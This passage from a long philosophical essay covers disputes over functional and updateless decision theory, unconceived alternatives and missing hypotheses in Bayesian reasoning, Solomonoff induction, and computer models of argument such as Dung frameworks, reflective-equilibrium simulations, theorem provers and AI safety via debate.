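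Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that FDT agents end up better off. Suppose their blackmailer faces 100,000 people who would pay and 100,000 who would refuse, as FDT agents do. All the payers get a letter and lose $100 million in total. Only 90 refusers get one, and they lose $90 million, so refusers do better overall. But among people who have received a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. As with Sleeping Beauty, both sides can accept every number and still disagree about what to count. Schwarz thinks a better test is how well a theory does in a given decision, however the person came to face it.

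Schwarz would instead get the advantages of refusing by changing what agents want. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit has an ordinary causal reason not to pay. This explains much of human behaviour without a new theory, but it doesn't help an agent whose goals are already fixed.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a more extreme case. A person has to take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there after simulating her and concluding that she would take the right box. Such predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends the left box. Someone with that policy almost never finds a bomb there, so saving the $100 is worth the risk unless she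 values her life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks any theory should recommend the better option to a person who knows exactly what each one will bring.

Demski replied that a decision problem should include how people get into it. He argued that MacAskill's description implies other, far more likely outcomes, and that a policy of taking the left box does best across all the outcomes. MacAskill had objected that people should not choose by their earlier expectations. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then tasted both kinds and preferred hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the best plan in this case is already "take whichever I turn out to like". This answer corrects a misunderstanding of UDT but does not resolve the disagreement about the bomb.

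A commenter noticed that the case is ambiguous about whether the simulated person also saw a bomb. If she did not, a real person who sees one knows that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, and under UDT she should also take the right box. The theories conflict only if the simulated person saw a bomb too. In that case, some defenders say that someone looking at the bomb may herself be the simulation. Critics who take the case to stipulate that she is real will not accept this.

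MacAskill's other objections concern what counts as running the same function. A predictor might rely only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. Nothing in that predictor resembles the chooser's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, although the argument from expected winnings is the same as before. MacAskill also imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the same function as ours if people there read the sign the opposite way, and a different function if they read it as we do. He concludes that no fact independent of interpretation settles whether a predictor is running someone's algorithm. This objection is more damaging than the bomb case, because it threatens the theory's ability to give any answer and doesn't depend on intuition.

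### Supposing that a fixed function gives another answer

FDT would be incomplete even with a clear account of "the same function". A function that returns "one box" for a given input does so by mathematical necessity, yet an FDT agent has to consider what would follow if it returned "both". Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good theory of such suppositions FDT's main drawback.

FDT needs an account of what would follow if a program gave a different output, and ordinary logic doesn't supply one. Suppose a program can choose a $5 note or a $10 note, and someone who reads its code proves that it will take the $10. Then "if it takes the $5, it gets a million dollars" is true, because the program doesn't take the $5. "If it takes the $5, it gets nothing" is true for the same reason. Schwarz makes a similar point about mathematicians, who prove that there is no largest prime by supposing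 that there is one and deriving a contradiction. If FDT worked like that, anything would follow from supposing a different output, including that the closed box contains a round square.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty of reasoning about decisions an agent won't make to be technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. But mathematicians don't know which, whereas an agent may be able to work out its own decision. Assigning probabilities to unproved statements, as logical induction does, helps only until the agent has worked out its decision.

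Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They found that the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its real function had predicted the other one, which raises the same problem. Soares had named this as a research topic two years earlier. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) identified choosing policies and reasoning about logically impossible alternatives as two promising insights. Researchers have since worked out fairly well how a single agent should choose policies, but the problem of impossible alternatives remains open.

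### Calculation and other agents

Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, argues that UDT is wrong "in spirit rather than only in detail" in two areas, one of which is calculation. Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd it rewards people who would have paid had it been even. An agent that has not calculated the digit should plan to pay. A fully updateless agent would have to ignore the digit even after calculating it, but an agent that ignores everything it works out gains nothing from thinking. UDT 2 decides how long to think before it commits to a plan, so it depends on early guesses that may be very poor. Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about observations, but he is uncomfortable treating observation and calculation so differently.

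The other area is how updateless agents deal with each other. Two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. An updateless driver can commit never to swerve against an ordinary driver, who will predict this and swerve. Two updateless drivers each want to commit before taking account of what the other will do, and they crash if both commit to driving straight. Each has to make a more complicated decision with less thought, in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

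Dai published his own list of seven unsolved problems in September 2023. One concerns a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few followers of causal decision theory whom nobody can identify. Agents meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in Yudkowsky and Soares, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. If 99 out of 100 players cooperate, they earn about $990,000 each on average, and the lone defector earns $1,001,000. The defector has no reason to switch to UDT, which makes it harder to claim that UDT is simply the better theory. One commenter wasn't troubled, arguing that an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe it is like them.

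Another problem on the list concerns people who care especially about themselves. Before a woman is copied, she might agree that the copy in room 1 should give up $100 so that the copy in room 2 gets $200. Afterwards, the copy in room 1 may prefer to keep her money. UDT assigns values to whole histories of the world, so it assumes she has no such preference, but most people seem to have one. Dai also noted that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which humans can't do.

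### Whether this is progress

Dai suggested in 2023 that FDT's promoters might have interested more philosophers if they had said that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, instead of announcing a clear advance. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and as far as he knew nobody had definitively solved any of his seven problems.

By the standard of agreement, then, there has been little progress. But researchers now know, as they didn't in 2008, that choosing the best action and choosing the best plan can lead to different choices, even for a person who cares only about money and makes no mistakes. They can also state exactly when UDT is optimal. If a single agent faces a known game and judges plans by their expected value before the game begins, no plan does better than UDT's, by definition. Dai's critics can accept this result while rejecting this way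 of judging plans. The dispute has also narrowed. MacAskill accepts that people should often become the sort of person who keeps promises and cooperates, but he insists that which act is right is a separate question.

Discovering new problems is useful when people would otherwise have made mistakes about them, and some of these problems have everyday counterparts. For example, human drivers reportedly bully self-driving cars that they know to be cautious. A designer who chooses the safest action in each situation, without considering how the car's policy affects which situations arise, will fail to account for this.

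Academic decision theorists have also been looking for cases that a theory seems to get wrong and then repairing the theory. In 2007 Andy Egan published counterexamples to causal decision theory, and Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, designed a new theory to accommodate them while staying as close to causal theory as possible. The two groups differ about what counts as getting a case wrong. Wedgwood relies on intuitions about cases, whereas Dai gave great weight to whether an agent would endorse its own way of deciding. A theory of philosophical reasoning would have to explain how to weigh these against each other, and the history of UDT doesn't explain that.

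*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, along with new counterexamples to both older theories. In reply to Dai's list of problems, one researcher argued that they all reduce to two unfinished parts of a new mathematical theory of learning agents. When Dai pressed for details about a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the researcher found that some earlier claims about such games were wrong. In the corrected account, identical agents all cooperate, but sufficiently different ones may not. Dai remarked that new problems tend to appear whenever a solution looks close.

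Positions have changed little since then. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), Bentham's Bulldog argued, among other things, that followers of FDT would not be better off if a government tortured everyone who believed in it. One reader replied that an imagined government could do the same to believers in any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had excluded such cases by claiming success only on "fair" problems, in which outcomes depend on what agents do and not on how they decide. But they conceded that they could not yet define fairness precisely.

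The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes to resolve it by no longer presenting UDT and its relatives as theories of which choice is best. The same recommendations would instead be based on something like cooperation with one's past self. The man whom Omega asks for $100 would then pay for roughly the same reason people keep promises. This makes paying seem less strange, but he could still ask why he should be bound by a promise he never made.

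## Missing hypotheses and the generation of new ideas

Decision theorists who weighed causal theory against evidential theory in the 1980s were working from an incomplete list of theories, because hardly anyone had yet proposed choosing a whole plan instead of a single act. Weighing the two theories more carefully would not have completed the list. Philosophers of science call a serious theory that nobody has thought of yet an unconceived alternative. If such theories probably exist, people may have reason to trust their present theories less, in philosophy as well as in science.

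### Stanford's argument

Kyle Stanford, an American philosopher of science, set out the problem in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares it with older worries about rival theories. In Bas van Fraassen's example, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or drifts at a constant speed, so no observation could favour either version. Stanford thinks such cases prove little, since a sensible Newtonian can have no opinion about the drift. He worries instead about rivals that fit today's evidence as well as the accepted theory does, but that later evidence could favour.

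Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes', then to Newton's, and then to today's. According to Stanford, the evidence people had at each stage also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had thought of yet. He believes this has happened repeatedly in almost every field and is therefore probably happening now. He calls this argument the New Induction and accepts that history makes its conclusion probable but doesn't prove it.

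Philip Kitcher had already answered the older worries in 1993 by demanding, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". That demand is reasonable if the only reason to suspect a rival is that one is possible. But Stanford points to a record of past failures, which is evidence even if he can't name the next theory.

The main reply is that today's theories differ from the ones scientists abandoned. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, makes this exact. Let a be the probability, before anyone searches, that a theory has no equally well-supported serious rival. Let f be the probability that scientists would have found such a rival if there were one. If they have found none, the probability that there is none becomes

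1 / (1 + (1 − f) × (1/a − 1))

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a theory has no rival. If scientists had a 90% chance of finding any rival that existed, their failure to find one raises the probability that there is none to 91%. If they had only a 20% chance, it rises to just 56%. Dellsén thinks the chance of finding a rival depends on things people can check, such as how long scientists have accepted the theory and how their community works. He accepts that Stanford is right about some theories, and he defends belief only in those that have survived a good search.

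Stanford has replied that modern science may not be better at searching for new theories than earlier science was, because peer review and competition for large grants can make researchers more cautious about radical ideas than the amateurs of earlier centuries were. In that case, a thousand physicists working on variations of one theory would raise f less than we would expect from their number.

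Anjan Chakravartty called the New Induction a "red herring". He thinks a good answer to an older argument, that successful theories have often turned out to be false, would also answer Stanford. Magnus (2009) disagrees, because the New Induction also explains why science falls short when it does. Scientists can choose well among the theories they have and still be wrong if the best theory isn't among them.

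### Unconceived objections in philosophy

Mizrahi's *The Problem of Unconceived Objections* applies the argument to philosophy, with objections in place of rival theories. Bertrand Russell defended the view that a proper name is a disguised description, and decades later Saul Kripke raised what many philosophers consider serious objections. In 1936 A. J. Ayer proposed a test for whether a sentence is meaningful. He revised it in 1946, and Alonzo Church found a serious objection to the revised version in 1949. Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge are another example. Mizrahi concludes that any current philosophical theory probably faces a serious objection nobody has thought of, and that we should probably not believe the theory.

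Mizrahi also concludes that answering objections to a claim does not support it. William Alston answered seven objections to his view that perceiving God can help to justify beliefs about God. Critics then raised others, including that similar experiences convince some people there is no God. Mizrahi compares this to drawing balls from an urn with one red ball and a hundred blue ones. If someone replaces each blue ball she draws with another blue one, her chance of drawing the red one never improves. Likewise, he thinks there is always another objection, so answering one makes the theory no more likely.

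The urn model assumes that objections never run out, which is the point in dispute. Dellsén's formula gives a better account. If able critics would probably have found a fatal objection, their failure to find one supports the theory. The strength of that support depends on how good philosophers are at finding such objections. The long wait for Gettier's objection suggests that they can be slow, but Mizrahi's list contains only theories that ran into problems, so it can't show how common such problems are.

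His argument also works better against theories than against answers. Someone who must take either one box or two has no third option, and the new decision theories mainly offered new reasons for taking one box. New reasons can favour either side. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that insects matter morally. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the next important argument will raise her confidence to 95%, and a one-third chance that it will lower it to 50%. The average is still 80%, so she has no reason to change her mind yet, but she does have a good reason to wait before doing anything irreversible. She should lower her confidence now only if she expects new arguments to go against her on average.

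Mizrahi's thesis is itself a philosophical theory, so by his own reasoning people should probably not believe it either. He later argued that Stanford's position defeats itself in a similar way.

The problem is worse in philosophy mainly because philosophers have fewer ways to find out that a hypothesis is missing. A physicist with the wrong list of theories may eventually get a result that none of them predicted. Muntean (2025) describes another advantage of the sciences, which is that evidence about one theory can rule out alternatives to another, including some that nobody could have conceived in the second theory's own terms. For example, the evidence for relativity already counts against any theory of vision that needs signals faster than light, even one nobody has invented yet. Philosophical theories have fewer well-tested related theories to constrain them.

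### What a missing hypothesis does to a Bayesian

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a fever. She gives flu a probability of 60%, a bacterial infection 30%, and everything she hasn't thought of 10%. The patient then develops a rash that appears in 1% of flu cases and 2% of bacterial infections. To apply Bayes' theorem, she multiplies each illness's probability by the chance of the rash given that illness, which gives 0.006 for both. If she ignores the remaining 10%, each illness ends up with a probability of 50%.

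A colleague then suggests a tropical fever that causes this rash in half of all cases. The doctor decides that she would have given it 5% at the start, out of the 10% she had set aside. Leaving out the other 5%, the figures are:

| Illness | Starting probability | Chance of the rash | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 16% |
| Bacterial infection | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 16% |
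| Tropical fever | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 68% |

The doctor's figure of 50% for each illness was arithmetically correct, but dividing by the total hid how unlikely the rash was under both. The total, about 1.3%, was the chance of the rash if flu and bacterial infection were the only possibilities. A number that low was a sign that the patient might have something else.

But a small total doesn't always mean that a hypothesis is missing. Any particular sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, and that is no reason to doubt the coin. An improbable result is suspicious when some other hypothesis would have made it much more probable, but the doctor hasn't thought of that hypothesis.

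### Making room for new hypotheses

The simplest fix is to include a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", in the calculation. The doctor already gives it 10%, but she also needs to know how probable the rash would be if it were true. If she says 1%, the catch-all's probability falls to about 8%, and if she says 50%, it rises to about 81%. The catch-all makes no predictions, so she has no basis for choosing a figure.

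Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism (2016) accepts this. One version keeps the catch-all but leaves its numbers unspecified. The doctor may then say that the two illnesses are equally likely, or that each has a 50% chance if the answer is one of them, but not that flu has a 50% chance outright. When someone thinks of the tropical fever, she takes its probability from the catch-all and reconsiders the old evidence, as in the table. She still has to decide how much to take, and she does this after seeing the rash, when it is tempting to give too much to a hypothesis that explains it. If she had given the tropical fever an initial probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, its final probability would be 4% instead of 68%.

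The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø study how a person's beliefs should change when she becomes aware of new possibilities. Under their rule, called reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If a doctor thought flu was twice as likely as a bacterial infection, learning of a tropical fever she hadn't known about should not change that ratio.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this can't be a general requirement. Suppose the doctor had never heard of flu vaccines and realises that her patient might have had one. Flu now seems less likely compared with a bacterial infection. A defender of the requirement can reply that she has learned a fact, that many people get vaccinated, as well as a new possibility. But discoveries in philosophy often involve both. Someone who first hears of the stopped clock learns of both a new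 kind of case and a reason to doubt a definition.

All these repairs describe what to do once a colleague has suggested the tropical fever, but none of them describes how the colleague thought of it.

### An agent whose list is already complete

Solomonoff induction can also be missing hypotheses, even though its list contains every program that could be producing the data. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, showed this with a story. Aliens offer to sell people black boxes that they say can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this, so the list has no hypothesis in which a box really does it. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistake. The AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud still forbids people to buy the boxes, because it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and concludes that the sample has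 been right by pure chance. More testing can't change this, because Bayes' theorem updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

A longer list of hypotheses that includes these boxes still omits stronger boxes, which do for the improved machines what the first ones do for ordinary programs. Dai had earlier proposed weighting hypotheses by the length of their descriptions in set theory, a language that can express almost all of mathematics. That proposal leaves out a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true, because such a language can't define truth for its own statements.

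*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* adds a second argument. Suppose someone claims that a rule P gives every whole number the right probability for its simplicity. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some numbers must get less than one chance in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). The smallest of these has a short description, "the smallest number to which P gives less than one chance in a googol", so a preference for simplicity should give it a higher probability than P does. Any replacement for P has the same problem. One reader objected that a description doesn't count if no program can use it to find the number. Dai answered that we can't rule out that physics allows a device that finds the number and shows it to us.

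Norton's *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* challenges a similar hope in the philosophy of science, that we could use fixed rules to calculate how strongly any evidence supports any claim.

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai argues that a highly intelligent agent with Solomonoff's weighting could never realise that the weighting was wrong, although humans apparently can. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that if a brain works like a program, then one of the programs the agent considers predicts the box's behaviour just as a person who trusts the box would. That program gains weight whenever it predicts better than the others, so the agent's predictions end up as good as the person's, whatever the agent officially believes.

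Dai's counterexample uses the busy beaver numbers. The nth is the largest number of 1s that a machine with n states can print before it stops, and these numbers grow faster than any sequence a program can calculate. His sequence is all 1s except for a 0 at each position given by the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th busy beaver number, and so on. A person can state this rule in one line, but the number of digits a program needs to place the zeros correctly roughly doubles with each further 0. The agent therefore keeps missing the zeros. The limit on its mistakes doesn't apply, because no program produces the whole sequence.

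A critic objected that the person in this example has an unfair advantage because she already knows that busy beaver numbers are involved. Dai agreed that explaining how anyone could suspect this without a hint was a deep problem. She also could not calculate when the zeros arrive, so her advantage depends on being allowed to state predictions as formulas instead of ordinary numbers. Yudkowsky granted that an agent reasoning in a logical language might make better decisions in such a world, but not that it would predict its experiences better.

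Others doubted that anyone could recognise a genuine box. A fake might answer "it stops" only when there is a proof of this shorter than some enormous length. A program could be behind such a fake, so Solomonoff's list includes it, and no ordinary test would expose it. One participant designed a test that would:

1. Write a program that searches all proofs up to that length for a proof that this very program stops.
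2. Have it run forever if it finds one, and stop if it doesn't.
3. Ask the box whether the program stops.

If the proof system never proves anything false, the search must fail, so the program stops. A genuine box will answer correctly and the fake will not. Nobody has to run the program, which could take longer than the universe will last. But the tester has to guess which proof system the fake uses, and can never be sure of having tried them all.

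Someone also asked why we should assume that human intuition is right when it conflicts with the universal prior. Dai himself had suggested in 2005 that the intuition might be wrong. A correspondent signing as Ben thought the paradox would disappear if a reasoner gave probabilities to claims based only on evidence it had experienced. Such a reasoner could forecast what the box will answer next. But philosophers usually want to know what things are, and the reasoner would have no opinion about what the box is beyond what its experience supports.

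Dai's example shows that even an infinite list can lack a hypothesis that people take seriously, but not that machines in general are worse than people at considering such hypotheses. Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem is a finite text, and a computer can check every step. A machine that reasons with sentences can therefore consider the aliens' claim that their box solves the problem, even though the machine can't solve it. Dai's agent can't consider the claim because its designers allowed it only hypotheses that are programs.

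### Where new hypotheses come from

Dai found it surprising that people can do better than his agent, since evolution could not have prepared them for a future need for philosophy. He offered three explanations but couldn't tell which was right: nearly all minds have philosophical ability and his agent is an odd exception, evolution produced the ability as a side effect of something else, or humans were lucky.

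One commenter parodied the puzzle by asking why human eyes are so good at astronomy, when our ancestors had no use for galaxies. Eyes that can spot a predator at dusk can also see stars. Another pointed out that babies have to learn that hidden objects still exist. If people learn even their most basic concepts, the same ability could let them learn stranger ones. A third suggested that people use many unrelated rules of thumb, which seldom all fail on the same case. This might explain how people notice that one way of thinking has gone wrong, but it doesn't explain which rule to trust when they disagree. A fourth warned that people would never notice a blind spot that also hid the evidence for it, so their record of correcting mistakes may overstate how good they are at it.

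A machine can produce alternatives without any of these abilities. André Kukla gave a recipe for producing a rival to any theory by supposing that the theory is right about everything we can observe but otherwise false, or that the world obeys it only while somebody is looking. Stanford answers that these rivals are versions of Descartes' deceiving demon, which threatens every belief equally and doesn't help scientists find where their theory is weak. The number of proposals a machine makes is therefore a poor measure of its creativity. The proposals must be ones that people who know the subject would take seriously, and in philosophy only other philosophers can judge that.

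Dai doubted that machine learning could capture how people propose ideas. Philosophers often only recombine what they have read, though this is a common reason to doubt that language models can propose ideas as people do. In 1948, Russell described a man who reads the right time from a stopped clock, to show that a true belief may not be knowledge. Fifteen years later, Gettier constructed cases in which the believer also has good reasons, and used them against the usual definition of knowledge. This was new because it changed philosophers' minds about a definition they had thought safe.

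One could test a language model by training it only on texts from before 1963, when Gettier published his objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief, and then asking it what is wrong with that definition. A model trained on later texts may remember the answer, and in less famous cases the judges may not know the paper it is repeating. Even a successful test would not show that judges can recognise a good objection that nobody has made before, because Gettier's has already persuaded them. If a model offered ten thousand objections to a theory and a philosopher spent an hour on each, reading them would take about five years of full-time work.

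People could also use models to look for things people have missed, and Dellsén's formula applies to that search. Suppose there is an even chance that a theory has a fatal objection, and that each model would find it half the time. If one model finds nothing, the probability that there is no such objection rises to 67%. If ten models search independently and find nothing, it rises to 99.9%. But models trained on the same texts may all overlook the same things, in which case ten failed searches provide no more evidence than one.

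## Computer models of argument and debate

Once someone finds a new objection, programs can already work out which other arguments it defeats. Other programs search for proofs, argue a case in front of a judge, or simulate people changing their minds in a dispute. Each program does part of what philosophers do, but needs people to supply something first.

### Arguments and attacks

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. A program uses only the pattern of attacks, not the contents of the arguments, to work out which arguments a person could reasonably accept together.

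Suppose three people are discussing whether bees feel pain:

- C: Bees feel pain, because they rub any spot that acid has touched.
- B: The rubbing is only a reflex, because bees without brains do it too.
- A: The experiment with brainless bees was faulty.

Suppose argument A attacks argument B, and B attacks argument C. Nothing attacks A, so A stands and defeats B. Since only B attacks C, C stands as well.

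Dung's definitions make this exact. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for everything that attacks the argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if none of its members attack one another and it defends all of them. Dung then offers several rules for choosing among admissible sets, including these two:

- To find the grounded set, start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument that they defend, and repeat until there is nothing to add.
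- A preferred set is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.

For the bees, both rules pick out A and C. They differ when A and B attack each other, as the arguments for one box and two boxes do in Newcomb's problem. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty, and a cautious person who follows it accepts neither. But A and B each attack their own attacker, so each is a preferred set on its own, and a bolder person may accept either one. Many philosophical stalemates look like this, in that each camp can answer the other and a bystander has no reason to join one rather than the other.

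Even cautious rules for accepting arguments can give different results. Let A be the view that only consequences matter and B the view that only duties matter, and suppose they attack each other. Both attack C, the argument that a doctor may lie to spare herself an awkward conversation, and C attacks D, the argument that she should tell her patient the truth. There are two preferred sets, A with D and B with D. Someone who accepts whatever belongs to every preferred set will accept D, but someone who accepts only the grounded set will not, because that set is empty. The choice of rule therefore determines whether people must settle their moral theory before they can agree that the doctor should be honest.

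People have to supply the arguments, the attacks and the rule. Listing the attacks is often the hardest part, because philosophers disagree about which arguments attack which. For example, someone could reply to B that reflexes can hurt too, in which case B doesn't attack C. Dung's original frameworks also treat every attack as equally strong. Later researchers let attacks differ in strength, but people have to supply the strengths too.

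The philosopher John Pollock went further and built a theory of rationality into a program called OSCAR. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a theory of rationality can be correct only if someone can implement it. OSCAR reasons from considerations that support a belief until something defeats them. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, there is a strong reason to believe that any given ticket will lose, but the thousand beliefs together contradict the fact that one ticket wins. On Pollock's account, the thousand reasons defeat one another, much as A and B do above. OSCAR is an explicit theory of one part of philosophical reasoning, but Pollock died before finishing it.

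### Simulated disputes

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz published simulations of people who change their minds as they argue. Each agent's position marks sentences as true or false. A position is coherent if every sentence and its negation get opposite marks and no argument in the debate leads from premises marked true to a conclusion marked false.

The earlier argument was that suffering matters wherever it occurs, that insects suffer, and that the suffering of insects therefore matters. A person can accept or reject each of these three claims, which gives eight combinations. The argument rules out only one, accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion. Someone who holds that position can become coherent by changing their mind about any one of the three claims.

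In Betz's simplest simulation, two agents start with random opinions on 20 sentences. The computer adds random arguments, and each agent moves to the coherent position closest to its previous one, breaking ties at random. In other versions, the agents share some background beliefs, or there are up to six agents. In still others, the arguments are "controversial", meaning they support a speaker's own position or attack an opponent's.

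Betz also designated one position as the truth, to find out whether the agents approached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that in single runs, argument could move the agents closer together or further apart, and towards the truth or away from it. On average over many debates, controversial argument tended to produce agreement and tracked the truth better.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain the average result. Twenty sentences allow about a million complete positions. If every new two-premise argument ruled out an eighth of the remaining positions, about a hundred arguments would leave only one, and everyone would hold it. That position would be the true one, because a valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The simulation therefore assumes that the arguments are valid and that every agent recognizes this. It also assumes that agents give every opinion equal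 weight when they change their minds, so an agent would give up "torture is wrong" as readily as a claim about the nerves of bees.

Other assumptions lead to other results. The philosopher Kevin Dorst uses simulations to argue that fully rational people who aim for accuracy can predictably come to disagree more if they look harder for flaws in the evidence against their current views. Each result could be right about some disputes. To find out which one describes philosophy, someone would have to study how philosophers read their opponents.

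### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers say that they work by reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. Critics have long complained that this is too vague to be a method. In 2021 Claus Beisbart, Betz and Georg Brun answered with a formal model that a computer can run. The model scores a combination of principles and judgements on three measures:

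- fit, which is how well the principles account for the judgements;
- simplicity, which is higher when a few principles imply a great deal;
- faithfulness, which is how close the judgements remain to those the person started with.

The overall score is a weighted sum of the three. The computer alternates between finding better principles for the current judgements and finding better judgements for the current principles, and it stops when neither changes. The simulations showed that the method can be specified consistently and that it behaves broadly as its advocates expect.

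A simplified version of the scoring shows how the result depends on the weights. Suppose a woman has ten moral judgements. The principle "do whatever produces the most happiness" agrees with nine of them but conflicts with the tenth, that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. She could give up the tenth judgement, which would leave fit and simplicity at 1 but lower faithfulness to 0.9. Or she could add a second principle against killing, which would leave fit and faithfulness at 1 but lower simplicity to 0.5.

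| Weights for fit, simplicity, faithfulness | Give up the judgement | Add a principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

With the first set of weights she should accept that the surgeon may kill, and with the second she should not. Moral philosophers disagree about this, and the model represents their disagreement as a difference in a few weights, but it does not determine what the weights should be. Its users also supply the starting judgements and the list of sentences from which it builds principles, so it can never arrive at a principle that is not on the list.

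### Proofs in metaphysics

Computers have proved theorems since 1956, when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The philosopher Edward Zalta and his collaborators apply later programs to metaphysics, using Zalta's theory of abstract objects, which he states as axioms. Prover9 searches for proofs from the axioms, while its companion Mace searches for counterexamples, meaning situations in which the axioms hold and the proposed theorem doesn't. One theorem proved this way is that every possible world is maximal, so that for any claim, either the claim or its negation is true there.

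A prover can also show that an argument needs fewer premises than its author thought. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta had formalised Anselm's medieval argument for the existence of God with three premises, and Prover9 found a proof that uses only one of them. Readers who reject the conclusion then know which premise to examine.

The best-known result concerns Kurt Gödel, who left notes containing his own proof that God exists. Gödel calls some properties "positive" without saying much about what that means, and defines God as a being that has every positive property. Christoph Benzmüller and his colleagues gave the argument to theorem provers, which discovered that Gödel's original assumptions contradict one another. Nobody had noticed this before. The contradiction arises as follows:

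1. Gödel defines an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily brings with it every property the thing has.
2. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself. So it is true, in an empty way, that anything with this property would have every other property too. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
3. He defines a thing as necessarily existing if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. A necessarily existing thing would therefore require that something be different from itself, which is impossible.
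4. But he also assumes that necessary existence is a positive property, and his axioms imply that something could have any given positive property.

So necessary existence is both possible and impossible. The logician Dana Scott's transcription of the proof avoids this contradiction by requiring that an essence be a property the thing actually has.

The provers also confirmed that Gödel's assumptions imply "modal collapse", meaning that everything true is necessarily true. If a bee lands on a flower, for example, it follows that the bee could not have done otherwise. Later versions of the argument by C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting avoid this in different ways.

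These results are as reliable as anything in philosophy, but their scope is narrow. No prover can determine whether necessary existence is a positive property, and people, not provers, decided that the conclusion did not justify accepting modal collapse. People also have to translate the prose into symbols, and a skilful critic can usually reject the translation. Provers remove disagreement about what follows from what, but that is seldom the main source of disagreement.

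### Debate before a judge

The other programs in this section work on arguments that people give them, whereas *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that AI systems supply the arguments. Two AIs answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train the AIs by having them play against copies of themselves, as they do for Go.

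In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which looks warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only needs to follow each point once someone has made it, and doesn't have to know about passports in advance.

To explain how much a judge could learn this way, Irving and colleagues use the complexity classes that Dai borrowed for his picture of philosophy as endless debate. They replace the human with a simple program, H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. If a single AI presents one argument x, the judge can answer a question q correctly whenever the following holds exactly when the answer is yes:

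there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

These are the problems in NP. With an opponent who can reply, and then a reply to the reply, the condition becomes:

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

If the number of turns may also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, this covers every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Such games lie within PSPACE because a program can try every line of play while remembering only the current one. Conversely, by a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as such a game. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and nearly all computer scientists believe that it includes much more, though nobody has proved it.

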